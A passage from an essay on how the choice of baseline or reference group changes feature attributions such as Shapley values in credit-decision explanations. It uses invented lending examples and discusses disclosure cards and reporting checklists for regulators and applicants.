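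A weaker version of this view is that a shared convention is enough. Pliatsika, in *We need to explain our explanations*, describes the common proposal that everyone should use one standard method, typically with the training data as the baseline. A standard would spare readers a list of technical choices and make models easier to compare, which would help a regulator overseeing many lenders. Pliatsika replies that a standard method also fixes which question gets answered, and it may not be the one the recipient asked. Even with complete causal knowledge, in Pliatsika's view, someone would still have to decide whom to compare the case with and which outcome to explain.

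### Averaging over many baselines

If no single baseline is better justified than the others, a user can combine many of them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value* that one baseline is often not enough for integrated gradients. They construct a set of baselines that corresponds to the subsets of features in a Shapley calculation, and their results closely followed the Shapley values in a simple simulated grid world. Expected gradients similarly uses rows of data as baselines. With both methods, one odd baseline no longer determines the result. But Shapley values need a baseline too, so agreement with them doesn't show that the choice has become less arbitrary.

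Attributions averaged over different reference populations sometimes agree. In Merrick and Taly's bicycle rental model, temperature had the largest attribution under all three ways of drawing the references, at 47, 50 and 60 rentals. The attributions for their income model did not agree, because the uniformly drawn people were so unlike the real ones.

Pliatsika points out that, by completeness, changing the reference group changes the total attribution by the difference between the groups' average outputs. For the invented lender's near-cutoff applicants and all its applicants, that difference is 24 points. Completeness constrains only the total. When the reference is a mixture of the two groups, the ranking of the features depends on how much weight each group gets.

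| Feature | All applicants | 60% all applicants, 40% near-cutoff | Near-cutoff applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −15 | −11 | −5 |
| Card utilisation | −10 | −14 | −20 |
| Late payments | 0 | −12 | −30 |
| Credit history | −12 | −9.6 | −6 |
| Total | −37 | −46.6 | −61 |

Income is the leading reason when near-cutoff applicants have less than a quarter of the weight in the mixture. Utilisation leads between a quarter and a half, and the late payment leads above a half. The mixture can therefore give the applicant utilisation as the leading reason, even though it does not lead under either group alone.

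A regulator couldn't assess that reason without knowing the weights. Averaging is more useful to the model reviewer, since attributions against a large fixed sample are steady enough to compare from month to month. The reviewer would still have to check the individual comparisons, because effects with opposite signs cancel in the average.

### The baseline as part of the question

Merrick and Taly argue that the references are an input to an explanation, not a detail of the software, and that a user should first state a contrastive question and then pick the references that fit it. On this view, income correctly explains why the applicant scored below the average applicant, and the late payment correctly explains why the applicant scored below people who barely passed.

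Sarpong and Commey's taxonomy, published in July 2026, turns this into a rule. They cite work by Sturmfels and others in which integrated gradients with a zero baseline and with an average baseline could differ in the sign of most features. They count such dependence as a fault only when researchers leave their baseline unstated or present a result that depends on it as canonical. Otherwise, they say, the method is working correctly. When two explanations conflict, they propose that a reviewer first confirm that both explain the same output with the same features, then compare the baselines and the ways of filling in missing features, and then measure the approximation error. They conclude that the methods really disagree only if all of these match.

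Pliatsika illustrates the view with an invented survival show that rejects everyone whose muscle mass is 50 or less and accepts everyone above 100. Between those values, men go on a waiting list, but women do only if their height measure is above 50. The show rejects a woman with a muscle mass of 91 and a height of 47, and her agent asks why she isn't on the waiting list. With all contestants as the baseline, muscle mass gets the largest attribution, and sex also gets a large one. With waiting-listed contestants as the baseline, muscle mass gets no attribution and sex becomes the main reason. The second explanation fits the agent's question, because only a different sex or a greater height would have put her on the list.

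Pliatsika changed two things at once, however. The second explanation also has a different target, the output that the attributions divide up. It explains whether the model's answer is "waiting list" and ignores the difference between rejection and acceptance. The target can matter even when the baseline stays the same. Suppose the first lender compares the applicant with one person who has the average values of the near-cutoff group and scores 626. The score itself and the decision to approve give different attributions:

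| Feature | Effect on the score | Effect on approval |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −5 | −1/12 |
| Card utilisation | −20 | −5/12 |
| Late payments | −30 | −5/12 |
| Credit history | −6 | −1/12 |

Either the late payment or the higher utilisation is enough to bring the person below 620, so the two count equally as reasons for the refusal, although the late payment lowers the score by more points. Income and credit history bring the person below the cutoff only when combined.

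The weakness of this view is that almost any baseline answers some question. A lender could compare the applicant with other applicants under 30, say so and claim nothing more. The lender would then satisfy Sarpong and Commey's rule while telling the applicant that every feature was favourable. Because the rule stops lenders from hiding a baseline but still lets them choose an irrelevant one, a regulator would also have to decide which question the lender must answer. The model reviewer has the least trouble, since a reviewer can ask several questions about one decision and keep all the answers.

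### Attributions as reasons for a decision

Other critics think the trouble lies in the attributions themselves. Kumar and colleagues object that a Shapley value combines many contrasts into one number that doesn't describe any one of them. Sarpong and Commey, who defend careful use of attributions, list three claims that researchers have made in published work and that attributions don't support without strong assumptions: that a feature caused the prediction, that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its attribution, and that the feature with the larger attribution matters more for the underlying phenomenon, such as repayment.

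The declined applicant could easily make the second mistake. Against near-cutoff applicants, utilisation gets −20, but lowering it by one percentage point adds only one point. Lowering it to the group's average would add the full 20 points and bring the applicant to 585, still far below the cutoff. The attribution also doesn't show that the deduction is justified, because it would be the same even if high utilisation did not predict default at all.

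Sarpong and Commey also cite a result by Bilodeau and others that no complete and linear attribution method can meet a faithfulness-style criterion. This result matters mostly for complicated models. In the invented lender's linear score, an attribution is exactly the number of points the applicant would gain or lose by matching the baseline on that feature. The CFPB's two example methods are attributions of this kind, so anyone who rejects all attributions as reasons must reject those examples too.

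The objection is also weaker for the model reviewer, who can use an attribution as a clue and then test it. Pliatsika compared contestants whom the survival show's model had wrongly rejected with similar contestants it had classified correctly. The wrongly rejected contestants had almost the same attributions as the rightly rejected ones, while those rightly put on the waiting list differed mainly in height. This suggested that the model gave height too little weight. Pliatsika then changed only the height of the wrongly rejected contestants, and the model's answer switched at about 50.3 instead of 50. A declined applicant can't run such a test, so they depend much more on the attribution being a good reason by itself.

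### Who chooses in practice

Merrick and Taly want the person who receives the explanation to choose the references consciously. But in their own example of a rejected LendingClub borrower, they chose the accepted applications as references themselves, based on a sensible guess about what such a borrower would ask.

In lending, the lender's staff or their software chooses the baseline. In their simulations, Feng and colleagues at Wells Fargo set it at the midpoint of each feature's range, which is fine for comparing two methods but doesn't help a lender decide whom to compare an applicant with. SHAP's default limit of 100 background rows also narrows the choice by pushing users towards small samples. Pliatsika repeated an example from SHAP's documentation that explains images of handwritten digits against 100 background images. Explanations based on two random draws of those images highlighted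 noticeably different pixels, so a user who follows the example leaves part of the choice to chance.

Giving the whole choice to applicants would not work well either. They don't know which groups the lender has records for, and the lender usually has to write the notice before they can ask anything. The lender has the records, but it also benefits from explanations that cause few complaints, and it can choose a reference group that keeps an awkward feature out of the explanation. The CFPB's official interpretation already limits the lender's choice a little.

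These roles could be combined. The regulator would say which comparisons are acceptable in a notice, and the lender would pick one before seeing any results and use it for every applicant. Applicants could then ask for a second comparison, for instance with approved people whose records resemble theirs. Pliatsika similarly suggests that audits may need the whole population as the baseline, while advice to individuals may need similar neighbours. An auditor should be careful here, because a population baseline shrinks the attribution of any disadvantage that most applicants share. Pliatsika also calls for research into which choices are easiest to manipulate.

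### What recipients ask for

There seems to be no published study that asks credit applicants which comparison they want. The nearest evidence is about how people in general ask for explanations. Tim Miller's survey, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), concludes that people ask for contrastive explanations but often leave the alternative unstated and just ask "why?". It also cites user studies by Lim and Dey of applications that respond to their surroundings, in which "why not ...?" was a common question. A declined applicant's "why?" is most naturally read as "why didn't you approve me?". This reading supports a baseline of approved applicants, but it doesn't settle whether to use all of them, those near the cutoff, or those similar to the applicant.

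The baseline could also come from what the recipient believes. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that existing techniques usually compare against the closest alternative that would change the model's decision. Its method uses a separate model to predict how the person would have reasoned, and contrasts the AI's reasoning with that. In lending, an applicant who expected income to decide the outcome would learn why the late payment mattered more. This is closer to norm theory than a fixed group is. But the researchers wanted to help people make better decisions themselves, not to explain a refusal.

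Bear and Knobe found that people's idea of normal mixes the average with the ideal, but this is only indirect evidence, because their participants judged everyday quantities, not explanations. In a simple direct study, researchers could show declined applicants the same refusal explained against several baselines, and ask which explanation answered their question and what they would do next.

### What a lender should disclose

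Pliatsika proposes a Shapley Value Explainability Card, a short table that accompanies an explanation. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use attributions. Both cover the whole method, and these are the entries that concern the baseline:

| Document | Entry | What the user states |
|---|---|---|
| Card | Intended context | Why someone produced the explanation |
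| Card | Reference | The data or group that the case is compared with |
| Card | Assumptions | How the method fills in missing features to make hybrid inputs |
| Card | Other | Any approximation, with its error |
| Checklist | Item 3 | The baseline, or the reference distribution and the number of samples |
| Checklist | Item 4 | The filling-in rule, such as marginal, conditional or a single baseline |
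| Checklist | Item 7 | Sample sizes, random seeds and uncertainty |
| Checklist | Item 10 | Known failure modes that apply |

Sarpong and Commey fill in their checklist for an imaginary credit risk model. The baseline is 1,000 samples from the training data, and the entry for item 7 reads "exact computation; no sampling error". The computation is exact for those 1,000 records, but a different 1,000 would give slightly different attributions. The baseline entry also doesn't explain why the training population is the right comparison, and that explanation would fit better in the card's field for the intended context.

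For the invented applicant, a lender could combine the two documents as follows:

| Entry | Statement |
|---|---|
| Intended context | Adverse action notice, explaining why the lender declined the application instead of approving it |
| Case and model | One applicant with a score of 565, under a linear score with a cutoff of 620 |
| Target | The score in points, not the yes/no decision |
| Reference | All applicants from the past year with scores from 620 to 635, who average 626 |
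| Filling-in rule | Marginal: missing values come from the reference applicants' records |
| Features | Income, card utilisation, late payments and credit history, each on its own |
| Approximation | None, because the lender used every record in the group |
| Result | Late payment −30, utilisation −20, credit history −6, income −5 |
| Known limits | Faults that near-cutoff applicants share get little or no attribution. Matching the group on one feature would not lead to approval. |
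| Other comparison | Against all applicants, the leading reasons are income (−15) and credit history (−12) |

Neither proposal includes the last row, but it is worth adding because it shows the reader how much the result depends on the reference group, which a description of that group alone does not. The applicant would need a much shorter version, such as a statement that the lender compared the application with those of people who only just passed, that none of them had a late payment, and that they used 40 percent of their card limit on average, compared with the applicant's 60 percent.

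### What disclosure doesn't solve

A complete card can describe a poor choice of baseline. A card for the comparison with applicants under 30 would have every field filled in correctly and still not give the applicant a reason for the refusal. Disclosure lets a regulator see such a choice and object to it, but an applicant may not realise that comparison with another group would have produced a different explanation.

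Cards may also be hard to read. People who want one standard baseline worry about the burden on recipients, and Pliatsika answers that hiding the choices would only give a false sense of objectivity. That is a good argument for making the information available, but it doesn't show that applicants will understand it. None of Pliatsika's five case studies tests a card on recipients, and Pliatsika calls for versions for less technical readers. Sarpong and Commey also present their checklist as a proposal that the field has not yet adopted.

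A description of the baseline may not be enough to reproduce an explanation. Hwang and colleagues say that explanations can vary with the training of the model, as well as with the sampling of background rows and feature subsets. A lender that reports "100 past applicants" without recording which ones can't recreate its notice if the applicant disputes it. Even with a full record, only someone with access to the model and the reference data can check that the lender made the comparison it describes. Applicants have neither, so a regulator or an independent auditor would have to check.
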